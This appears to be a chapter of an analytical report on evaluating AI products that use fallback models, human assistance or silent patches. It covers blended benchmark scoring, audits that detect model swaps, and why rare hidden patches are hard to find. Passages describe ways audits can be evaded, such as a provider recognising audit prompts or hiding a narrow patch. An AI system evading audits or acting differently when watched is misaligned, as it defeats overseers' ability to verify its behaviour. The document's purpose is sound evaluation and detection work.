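Official data on automated driving don't reliably show how well the cars drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the data that American regulators collect. California long required companies testing automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, or times when the automated system stops driving or a test driver takes over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in the middle of San Francisco, even if its cars are worse. The national road-safety regulator collects crash reports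 but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and several reports may describe the same crash.

A stronger study, which Lin and colleagues also discuss, compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving with benchmarks for human drivers. The cars had nobody at the wheel, so the result supports a claim about Waymo's service in the places where it operated. But that service includes remote staff, and the study can't show how safe the cars would be if the staff stopped answering. City officials worried about a mobile network failure would need a different test.

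Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator decides what claim the evidence has to support before using records collected for another purpose. The evaluator defines the ability in question, the opportunities to succeed or fail, the conditions, how events get into the records and who controls the data. The proposal is conceptual and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice, but it fits remote assistance well. To compare two taxi companies, for example, an evaluator would need the same definition of "assistance" from both, the number of miles or trips, similar streets and traffic, and some way to check the companies' logs. Only the companies have those logs, and they have an interest in the result.

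### What to ask about the people

A buyer who hears that a product is "95% automated" should first ask what the percentage measures, since orders, minutes and miles can give very different answers. The buyer should also ask which workers the company counts, and whether they include contractors in other countries and staff at a supplier. It also matters what those people do and whether they do it before or after the customer gets the result. Approving a prescription, entering a burger order and labelling old video all involve people, but they affect what the customer receives in different ways.

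To support a claim about the machine's own ability, the company also needs to disclose how it decides which tasks go to people and how the software performs on a fair sample of those tasks without help. If the claim is about growth, the company should also give the staff time per task and the results at a much higher volume. It can do all this without identifying its workers or publishing its software.

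At restaurants using Presto's own technology, restaurant staff did not have to step in on an average of 85% of orders. But at most of those restaurants, remote workers entered every order, and the version in use could not process any order without them. At the pilot locations, remote workers entered about 70% of orders.

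## How to score answers that were blocked or came from another model

Presto counted a drive-through order as automatic even when a worker in the Philippines had entered it. People who test Claude Fable 5 face a similar choice whenever a classifier flags a question and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. They can credit Fable 5 with the answer, mark it wrong, or leave the question out. In June 2026 the main independent testers made different choices, and on one science test Fable 5 ranked either second or 94th depending on the choice.

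### What the testers did in June

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch in cooperation with Anthropic. It turned the fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, which produces a blended score. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, putting it in first place and about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. About 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

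Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports results on legal, financial, coding and academic tests. The API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores in which every refusal counted as a failure.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, introduced a test of long professional tasks, such as animating a figure in 3D software or deciding which of two radiologists marked a chest X-ray correctly. They ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, which automatically hands flagged work to Opus 4.8. They separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work.

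The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its private test because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have meant handing over unpublished puzzles. This is a loss, because private questions are among the best checks on a product that has memorised or hard-coded the public ones. The foundation apparently objected to the terms and not to Anthropic, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave verified scores for another Anthropic model in July. At least one owner of a private test accepted the risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Fable 5 was statistically tied with Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games.

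### Three scores from one set of answers

Let f be the share of questions that the classifiers flag. Let a be Fable 5's accuracy on the questions they leave alone, and b the accuracy of the answers to flagged questions after fallback. One run of a test then gives three scores:

Blended score = (1 − f)a + fb

Refusals-as-failures score = (1 − f)a

Untouched score = a

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and Fable 5's classifiers target parts of the last two. Fable 5's blended score was 93.18%, and its score with refusals counted as failures was 55.56%. The difference, 37.62%, is fb, the share of all questions that were flagged and that Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 got 92% of the flagged questions right, then f, the share of questions flagged, is 37.62 ÷ 92, or about 41%, and a, Fable 5's accuracy on the other questions, is about 94%.

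The 92% is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Even without it, f must be between 37.6% and 44.4% and a must be at least 89%, because neither a nor b can exceed 100%.

A more important assumption is that both scores come from the same run, with Vals AI re-marking the flagged answers as wrong. If it ran the test twice, the 37.62 points would also include chance differences and any effect of Anthropic changing the classifiers between runs. Re-marking is more likely, because Vals AI describes doing that with a later model. Vals AI probably averaged at least two attempts, because the test has 198 questions and 93.18% of 198 is 184.5, which is not a whole number. The calculation still works if both scores average the same attempts.

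Anthropic's own score on GPQA Diamond was 94%, according to Mowshowitz, which fits the estimate for *a*. The safeguards therefore lowered Fable 5's accuracy for a chemist by about one point with fallback and about 38 points without it.

On the overall Vals Index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so fb is 0.22 points. Opus 4.8 scored about 70% on the index, and if it did equally well on the flagged tasks, the safeguards affected only about 0.3% of the work. A law firm could reasonably ignore the safeguards. The index averages several tests, though, so a buyer with a biology laboratory should look at the results for science questions instead.

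The blended and refusals-as-failures scores can be close even when the classifiers acted often, because the product fb is also small when the fallback model fails most of the flagged tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work on freelance projects with a professional's. Fable 5's work was good enough on 15.8% of the projects, and Opus 4.8's on 8.3%. If a fifth of Fable 5's projects had fallen back to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as on the rest, marking them all as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by less than two percentage points.

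Fable 5's classifiers blocked every task in ProgramBench, a coding test, so f was 100%. The blended score is therefore b, which is Opus 4.8's score under Fable 5's name, and the refusals-as-failures score is zero. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* says that Fable 5 still topped the test's ranking. BestHub is a weak source for the ranking, but with blended scoring a model could rank first without completing a single task.

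### What a blended score hides

Fable 5's first place on the Intelligence Index may also have depended on the scoring rule. If Opus 4.8 earned about 60% of the available marks on the 8% of tasks that fell back to it, counting those tasks as failures would lower Fable 5's score by nearly five points, leaving it roughly level with GPT-5.5 and behind Opus 4.8. This estimate is rough because the index isn't a simple percentage of correct answers.

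Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 looks safer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports scores of 53.3% for Fable 5 and 45.7% for Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's run, 9% of the questions fell back to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those questions as on the whole test, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score to about 49%. Fable 5 would still lead, by about 3.5 points instead of 7.6.

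Blended scoring can also be unfair to rivals. If another company's model has learned in training to refuse a question about viruses, it gets no marks for refusing, while Fable 5 gets a second attempt by a different model. A company could exploit this by putting its name on a weak model and routing difficult questions to a strong one. The blended score would still reflect what customers received but would be badly misleading about the named model.

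Artificial Analysis sensibly named the fallback model beside the score and published the 8% figure. Readers can't learn either fact from a leaderboard that shows only "Fable 5: 64.9".

### Why dropping the flagged questions isn't neutral

The untouched score may be less fair than it seems. Fable 5 wrote every answer it counts, but the classifiers determine which questions remain, and those questions are far from a random sample.

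Suppose a science test has 60 physics questions and 40 biology questions. Fable 5's classifiers flag all 40 biology questions, and the model gets 57 of the 60 physics questions right, or 95%. A rival with no classifiers gets 58 physics questions and 32 biology questions right, or 90% overall. Comparing 95% with 90% makes Fable 5 look better, although the rival did better on the questions both models answered. The tester has to rescore the rival on the same 60 questions, which gives it 96.7%.

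Comparing products becomes harder as more of them have their own classifiers. If three products each flag a different 20% of a test, only 40% of the questions are left to compare all three. Those questions are also the furthest from sensitive subjects, so the comparison would barely test security or medicine.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how far apart the scores can be. On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The blended score was 22.90% (60 tasks), and the refusals-as-failures score was 10.69% (28 tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore completed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, for an untouched score of 41.8%. With help from a fallback, the product completed 32 of the other 195, or 16.4%.

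These figures don't show why the two groups' results differ so much. The fallback models may be much weaker than Fable 5.1, or the flagged tasks may be harder. Running a fallback model by itself on all 262 tasks would help settle this. If it also did much better on the 67 than on the 195, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

### The puzzle in the Agents' Last Exam figures

Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that it did alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over or joined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. The overall pass rate should then be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%.

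The most likely explanation is that the separate rates come from a single run and the overall rate is an average of several. The public version of the test had 152 tasks. The only split of these tasks that gives both separate rates is 23 passes out of 101 untouched tasks and 9 out of 51 diverted ones. That makes 32 passes in total, or 21.1%, and a diverted share of 34%, close to the reported 35%.

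An overall rate of 22.0%, however, is about 33.5 passes, and half a pass can only come from averaging. The 20.9% rate on the 55 medium-difficulty tasks also includes half a pass, because it equals 11.5 passes. Sun and colleagues say they ran some configurations more than once, so chance differences between runs could easily explain the inconsistency of about one and a half tasks.

Counted in whole tasks, the leading models' scores are also close. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 24.0% of all the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% on the 101 untouched tasks with 23.8% for GPT-5.5, which is almost certainly GPT-5.5's score on the same tasks, because 24 out of 101 is 23.8%. GPT-5.5 therefore led by one task, which contradicts the article's general statement that Fable 5 ranked highest on questions it answered without fallback.

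Rescoring GPT-5.5 also helps to explain Fable 5's lower pass rate on diverted tasks. If GPT-5.5 passed 24 of the 101 untouched tasks, its overall rate implies that it passed about 12 of the other 51, or roughly 24%. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest, which makes it more likely that Fable 5's drop to 17.6% came from the switch to a weaker model. The evidence is thin, because a difference of three passes in 51 tasks could easily be luck and GPT-5.5's overall rate is an average of runs.

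The 17.6% also doesn't measure Opus 4.8 alone. Claude Code could switch models mid-task, so Opus 4.8 sometimes worked from Fable 5's files and plans, including any mistakes in them. In long tasks, b is the accuracy of whatever mixture of models completed the task.

### Why longer tasks trigger more blocks

The classifiers check an agent's work repeatedly, so a long task gives them more chances to flag something. If each step has a probability p of triggering a block, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one block in n steps is

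1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of being blocked, a task with 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one block, compared with 1% for a single question. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows why f can be much higher on a test of agents than on a test of short questions about the same subject.

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found this kind of late refusal in biology tasks. On most of its tests, more than half of the refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. Refusals often followed the model opening a data file, which suggests that the file's contents sometimes triggered the classifier. In such cases, the tester could not have predicted the refusal from the wording of the task.

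A tester measuring what the customer received is right to mark such a task as a failure, because an unfinished analysis may be useless. But a score of zero is a poor measure of the model's skill, since the first four commands may have been exactly what an expert would have run.

### When the patch is silent

All of these calculations require the tester to know which answers the patch affected. With a silent patch, the tester sees only one score, S, made up of ordinary answers and patched ones:

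S = (1 − f)a + fc

Here c is the accuracy of the patched answers. If the tester can at least be confident that f is no higher than some limit F, then a must lie between these bounds:

(S − F) ÷ (1 − F) ≤ a ≤ S ÷ (1 − F)

A lower bound below zero counts as zero, and an upper bound above one counts as one. In the earlier example, a product completes 40% of the tasks in an AI research benchmark. If a silent patch affected at most 30% of those tasks, a is between 14% and 57%. It can be as low as 14% only if every patched answer was right, which would be unlikely for a patch designed to make answers worse. If the patched answers were no more accurate than the others, a is between 40% and 57%.

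The tester may want to know what the model would score on the whole benchmark with the patch removed, including the tasks it affected. If the patch never turns a wrong answer into a right one, that score is between S and S + F, or 40% to 70% in this example. Without any limit on f, the upper bound is 100%, because the model might have completed every task.

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published the first independent results on June 9, when Fable 5 still had a safeguard that silently weakened its help with developing advanced AI models. Their counts of fallbacks could not include the weakened answers. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, and at that rate the effect on a general index would have been too small to notice. But 0.03% would not have been a usable value for the limit F on a benchmark about training language models.

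### How a lower capability score can be a higher safety score

On a test of harmful skills, each completed task raises the capability score and lowers the safety score. Suppose a model tries 100 times to write a program that breaks into a computer and, without safeguards, succeeds 80 times. If a classifier blocks 90 of those attempts, including 72 that would have worked, 8 still succeed. The capability score falls from 80% to 8%, and the safety score, measured as the share of attempts that fail, rises from 20% to 92%.

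Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but performed about the same with them. The safeguards had kept the improvement from reaching users, so someone who saw only the results with safeguards might wrongly conclude that the model's cyber skills had not improved.

If the product in the example passes the 90 blocked attempts to an older model, and that model completes 36 of them, 44 attacks succeed instead of 8. Fallback therefore makes the safety score much worse, even though it makes the blended capability score much better. A developer that reports capability with fallback on and safety with fallback off is describing two different products, and customers can't get both scores in the same one.

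Safety testers also need a set of harmless tasks, so that a product can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 still refused some benign biology tasks as well as dangerous ones. A useful test compares how many harmful tasks a safeguard stops with how many harmless ones it stops.

### Choosing a score

No single score covers all the uses that people make of these results:

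| Question | Score that answers it | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| What will someone get in Anthropic's apps, where fallback is on by default? | Blended | The flagged share and the name of the fallback model |
| What will an API customer get without setting up a fallback? | Refusals as failures | The flagged share for each subject |
| Is Fable 5 better than a rival at the work it does alone? | Untouched, with the rival rescored on the same tasks | The list of tasks that remain |
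| What could the weights do without safeguards? | A run of Mythos 5 on every task | The safeguards that were still active, if any |
| Do the safeguards prevent harm? | Harmful tasks completed with and without them | The fallback setting and the refusals of harmless tasks |

An outsider without access to Mythos 5 can calculate only a range for the question about the weights. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 completed 28 tasks alone. Without safeguards, it might have failed all 195 flagged tasks or completed them all, so its score could have been anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%.

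If a tester can also publish Mythos 5's score, the comparison shows how much the fallback lowered the product's score. Mythos 5's score should exceed the blended score by f(m − b), where m is the unprotected model's accuracy on the flagged tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two scores that R&D World (2026) lists from Anthropic's system card are 3.7 points apart, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back. Dividing 3.7 by 0.209 gives about 18 points, which is how much better Mythos 5 would have done than the fallback on the flagged trials if chance played no part. The loss for people whose work set off the classifiers was therefore much larger than the overall gap of 3.7 points suggests.

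Vals AI's format for Fable 5.1 is the most useful of those the testers have tried. For the two most affected tests, it gives both scores and the number of tasks on which a fallback helped, so readers can calculate a and b. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, fallback helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and the scores were 85.02% and 79.03%. The product completed 16 of those 23 tasks, and Fable 5.1 completed 86.5% of the tasks it attempted alone.

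### Testing again after the classifiers change

Outsiders had only three days to test the original Fable 5 before the June suspension, and the product was changing even then. Anthropic was replacing the silent safeguard and said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, that it was also tuning the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. The version that returned in July had another new classifier. The estimate that classifiers flagged 41% of GPQA Diamond may therefore no longer hold, and nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat the tests on the June product.

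The company Mercor tested Fable 5 both before and after the suspension. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) covers the June version, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* covers the one released in July. APEX-SWE, its software engineering test, has two halves:

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
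| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| APEX-Agents (law, banking and consulting) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss came from observability tasks, which involve finding faults from the records that running software produces. A classifier that wrongly flagged system logs as signs of hacking is a better explanation than a less skilled model, because Anthropic had announced a new classifier and the scores for legal and financial work hardly moved. Mercor writes that the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis, which suggests a less skilled model, but either cause would produce the same pattern. If safeguards caused the whole drop, they changed the result on at least 19% of the observability tasks.

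Retesting after every such change is expensive. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run Humanity's Last Exam once on Fable 5, and the published Agents' Last Exam results for Fable 5 cost $2,402. A tester with a limited budget could rerun the subjects that the classifiers target and a small sample of everything else, to catch surprises like the observability result.

The tests also change. Vals AI's page for Fable 5 showed a score of 75.15% on the Vals Index at launch in June, but it now shows 66.54%, presumably because the company has revised the index. Fable 5.1 scored 67.87% when it came out in September, so someone comparing that with the June score would conclude that the newer model was much worse. Snorkel AI, one of the funders of Agents' Last Exam, describes a version 1.1 of that test with 122 tasks, so results on it can't be compared directly with those from the 152 tasks used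 in June.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on the Intelligence Index and listed Fable 5 at 62, a four-point improvement. Compared with Fable 5's June score of 64.9, the improvement would be about one point. Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam had also changed, from 53% to 55.5%. New classifiers, a change in the test or ordinary variation between runs could each explain the difference.

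Artificial Analysis changed its measure of fallback at the same time. In June it had reported fallback on about 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. The share of tasks affected could have stayed the same or risen between the two reports, because a fallback model that answers a few short science questions writes very little compared with a model that spends hours on a programming job.

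Since Fable 5.1, a product may also have more than one fallback model. Both testers let Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 answer flagged requests, so fb becomes f₁b₁ + f₂b₂, with a separate share and accuracy for each model. A tester who reports only the total can't show whether a better score came from fewer blocks or from a stronger fallback model.

Results from different testers are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Vals AI gave it 85.02%, although both counted fallback answers. That 6.4-point gap is slightly larger than the six-point difference that Vals AI's choice of scoring rule made on the same test. Differences in the software that runs the agent probably explain some of the gap. To measure what fallback contributes, a tester should therefore compare scores from the same run.

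The same caution applies to Fable 5.2. In November, Anthropic reported that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Fable 5. Differences in the test set-up might explain some of that increase, but are very unlikely to explain all of it. Fable 5.2 was 0.7 points behind Mythos 5.2 on the test of scientific work by AI agents, the only row in which Anthropic gives scores for both. If that gap isn't chance, it equals f(m − b), the share of tasks flagged times the average drop in score on those tasks. The classifiers could have flagged 1% of the tasks and lowered the score on them by 70 points, or flagged 35% and lowered it by two points.

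## Whether outsiders can detect a hidden patch

Vals AI could publish scores for Fable 5.1 with and without fallback answers because Anthropic's API records which model wrote each answer. If a company discloses nothing, outsiders can only infer a patch from the product's answers, and they can easily infer one that isn't there. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith noticed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was answering questions it had recently failed, and concluded that hidden workers were correcting it.

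### The workers who weren't there

Smith described the evidence for a hidden patch in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022). In January he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and the answers contradicted each other. On March 18 he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times.

Smith also made up new questions that day. GPT-3 answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and that a box is easier to catch because boxes are larger. When Smith repeated the questions the next day, the reasons made sense. Several evasive answers had also become direct overnight, including one about whether to grade students with random numbers. OpenAI's documentation mentioned about 40 contractors who labelled data, and Smith inferred that they were writing better answers by hand.

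The statistician Andrew Gelman publicised the claim. OpenAI then told a reporter that it did not hire people to edit the model's answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken, although the overnight change still puzzled him. OpenAI did use contractors, but they produced examples for training the model, so their work went into the weights and was not a patch.

Smith said he had repeated some questions many times and got the same answer all day, which chance doesn't explain well. Chance is still a possible explanation for what he saw, because GPT-3 chose its words partly at random and could answer a question badly once and well the next time.

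A change of model is the most likely explanation for the different answers. OpenAI offered two versions at the time, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Users who tried Smith's questions on both found that the older version's answers resembled those of March 18 and the newer version's resembled those of March 19. The explanation is unproven because Smith did not say in his article which version he used on either day.

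The article also gives only one answer per day for most questions, so readers can't judge how much the answers varied. Smith tried a reworded question. GPT-3 now gave a direct answer about starting a campfire with a match or a bat, but an evasive one about starting a fire with a box or a match. He took this to confirm that people had fixed his exact question. One example can't show that, because language models often handle similar questions differently.

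A better experiment would have held back some questions. Smith could have written 40 questions on March 18, submitted 20 of them, and then submitted all 40 the next day, ten times each, to the same named version with the same settings. Only the first 20 would improve if workers were correcting answers to questions they had seen, whereas both halves should improve about equally if OpenAI had replaced the model. An improvement in the first half alone would rule out a general upgrade, but it would not prove that people wrote the answers, since OpenAI might have trained the model on users' questions.

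### Asking the model

Eric Holloway followed up Smith's article by interviewing GPT-3 for *Soylent AI is…people!*, published in Mind Matters. He asked whether an AI or humans were answering, and the answer was that humans were. Further answers described an unpaid team that chose from prewritten responses and adjusted them. Holloway concluded that people were supplying the understanding the algorithm lacked.

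The transcript contradicts itself. According to one reply, the model is not human, and according to the next, a human is answering because the model can't. GPT-3 also replied to a row of question marks that it would not respond.

A language model continues a text plausibly, so once a conversation implies that a person is present, the model writes what such a person might write. Some of Holloway's questions implied this, such as "Why do you pretend to be an AI?" GPT-3 could have produced much the same transcript whether or not any workers existed, so the transcript is almost no evidence either way. A denial would have been equally weak evidence, because a company like Nate could have programmed its app to deny that people were involved.

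Holloway had better evidence in the speed of the replies, which seemed too fast for a person to type. He asked GPT-3 about this and accepted its explanation that the replies were prewritten.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Since 2024, researchers have developed statistical audits that compare many answers with a reference. They designed most of these to detect when a company that sells access to somebody else's model saves money by serving a cheaper model under the same name, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely. An audit's quality depends on its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest company, and its power, which is how often it detects a real change.

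*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the suspect API and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A simple program then compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions where the characters match.

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If an answer from the reference and one from the API match at only 24%, the test statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24, or 12 points. If both sources served the same model, the mixed pairs would also match at about 30% and the statistic would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 points could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates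 the statistic. If almost no shuffle produces a value as large as 12, the two sources probably differ.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, this test had a median power of 77.4%. It detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%. The team then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 of them. At the 1% false-alarm rate they set, chance alone would produce fewer than one flag on average across the 31 services. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed.

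A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. On a coding test, the size of the statistical difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The answers from one company's version of a small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. That is a large deviation, but it doesn't prove that the company had swapped the model.

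*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect API. The auditor runs the published model locally and generates 100 answers to each of 100 real users' prompts. A program scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local model, then finds where the API's answer would rank among the 100 local ones. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the API's answers cluster near one end or in the middle, the API is not serving the published model unchanged.

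This test is particularly good at finding hidden instructions. The team added hidden jailbreaking prompts to two models and varied the share of requests affected from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test's power was between 0.86 and 0.90. For copies quantized to 8 bits, the power was only 0.05 to 0.13, so the test usually missed them. But the hidden prompts were meant to change a model's whole manner. A hidden sentence that made answers about chip design slightly vaguer would be much harder to find.

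### Questions that identify a model

A reseller's customer can't run a closed model locally but can often buy access from its developer. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the developer's API as the reference and ask about facts at the edge of the model's knowledge. For example, a model might always say that an obscure bridge opened in 1874. The date can be wrong, as long as the model gives it consistently and other models usually don't.

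The auditor collects questions that the reference model answers consistently, then asks them again to measure how often its answers change. Suppose the auditor concludes that this rate is at most 15%. If the suspect API gives 100 usable answers, about 22 that differ from the reference model's would be enough to reject the claim that the API serves the same model.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and caught all 155 swaps that might have benefited a dishonest reseller. They had no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 30 more with altered settings. If those 46 trials were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. In simulations where a reseller diverted only 15% of requests, the method detected it 95% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, an expensive recent OpenAI model, cost about 67 cents. The team also found that seven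 of 28 services on six reselling platforms did not match their references.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that relies on language models being bad at producing random output. The auditor asks for random digits or coin flips. One model might choose 7 far too often, while another might avoid repeating a digit. A program learns these patterns from labelled samples of the advertised model and its likely substitutes. The auditor then runs a small trial to work out how many requests the real audit will need.

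With 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% diversion to another model 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This average covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. The models in the other 54 pairs were too similar for IRIS to tell apart reliably. Many of these pairs were closely related models, which are natural choices for a company that wants to hide a swap. If the auditor has samples from the substitute model, IRIS can also estimate the diverted share of requests to within about four percentage points.

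IRIS has a limitation that matters more for hidden patches. A safeguard triggered by questions about chip design presumably wouldn't act on a request for random digits, so the result would be the same with or without it. Questions about obscure bridges have the same limitation. These methods identify the model that usually answers, and a patch on one subject doesn't replace that model.

### Honest settings that look like a swap

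Two honest companies can serve the same weights and produce noticeably different text. They may add their own system prompts, discourage repetition to different degrees, or choose different temperatures, which control how much chance affects the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of companies that offered the same open model and could tell the companies apart in 14 of them. The researchers attribute this to quantization and low-level software. A customer might object to the quantization but probably not to the software.

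Even a missing space can cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that one service left out the space at the start of each answer, and that the character-matching method of Gao and colleagues flagged the service every time. After they restored the space, the method flagged it only about 21% of the time, too rarely to count as a real difference by their standard.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed to tolerate legitimate changes to settings such as temperature. The auditor runs the advertised open-weight model locally and measures how surprising each of the API's answers is under that model. Changing the settings usually makes all the answers more or less surprising together, so the auditor first corrects for the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. Answers from a different model tend to stand out individually even after this correction.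 The auditor then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

The team ran the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and set the limit at a number of odd answers that each would exceed at most 5% of the time. The limits were between five and eight odd answers in 200. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a service diverted 10% of requests, a test of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test cases. The method failed almost completely in one case, where an older release of the same model wrote long answers.

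Allowing for differences between honest settings can make a test much weaker. Mei and colleagues applied the same allowance to adapted versions of the two tests that compare answers with a trusted copy, and neither ever detected a 10% diversion with 200 requests. The team tested its rivals' methods in its own set-up, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. But the result suggests that some of the power reported for earlier tests came from comparing an API with only one honest configuration.

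The audit also has to allow for the right settings. When the team removed repetition penalties from its list, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time in one set of tests. Even with the full list, a service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A system prompt is a patch, so these results are correct for someone looking for patches, though they are false alarms for a customer who wants to know whether the company swapped the model. The audit doesn't identify what the company added.

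### When the developer is the suspect

All five methods need a trustworthy reference. This works when the suspect is a reseller, but it is a serious problem when the developer of a closed model may have patched its own product:

| Method | Reference | What it could show about a developer's own closed product |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Published weights, or earlier answers from the same API | Whether the answers have changed since the earlier sample |
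| Zhu and colleagues | Published weights | Nothing, without the weights |
| Fang and colleagues | The developer's API | Whether its answers to the chosen questions have changed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Samples from the developer's API and likely substitutes | Whether another model now answers some requests |
| Mei and colleagues | Published weights and a range of honest settings | Nothing, without the weights |

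An outsider can look for a patch that a developer adds after release by saving the model's old answers and comparing them with new ones. The silent safeguard on Fable 5 was there from the first day, so there were no earlier answers without it to compare. A comparison with an older Claude model would have shown many differences, but nearly all of them would have come from Fable 5 being a new model rather than from the safeguard.

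A company may also recognise an audit and treat it differently from ordinary use, or make one model imitate another's habits. Audits are harder to recognise when their prompts resemble normal requests, but none of these methods guarantees that the auditor saw what customers see. Passing an audit is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a reader would infer from the published figures for statistical power.

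### Looking for a patch that rarely acts

These audits also use too few requests to find a rare patch. If a patch acts on 0.03% of requests, the rate Anthropic estimated for its silent safeguard, 200 ordinary requests would trigger it 0.06 times on average. As with blocks in long tasks, the chance of triggering it at least once in n random requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the trigger rate. A 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ p requests, or about 10,000 when p is 0.0003. On average, three of those 10,000 answers would be patched, and they would not be marked.

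A theorem by Zhang and colleagues accounts for the chance that the tester recognises a patched answer. If the tester would recognise a share q of patched answers, the number of requests needed becomes about 3 ÷ (p × q). For example, if the tester recognises one in five, the search takes about 50,000 requests.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the tester checks 10,000 answers and reports a patch if any of them looks suspicious. To keep the risk of a false report below 5%, an ordinary answer must look suspicious no more than about five times in a million. An error message that appears only when a filter acts could meet that standard, but the model gives slightly poor answers for ordinary reasons much too often for them to meet it.

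The tester can instead look for a lower success rate. Suppose the model completes 60% of a set of tasks normally and 50% when the patch acts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 390 affected requests and 390 comparable unaffected ones. If the patch acts on 0.03% of requests, the tester would have to send about 1.3 million random requests to collect 390 affected ones, and still wouldn't know which requests were affected.

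A patch is much easier to detect when the tester knows its target. If a patch acts on every question about training language models, the tester can write 390 such questions and needs no random requests. If it acts on only 30% of them, the success rate on the whole set falls from 60% to 57%, and the tester needs about 4,200 questions on the subject and as many comparison questions to detect the drop.

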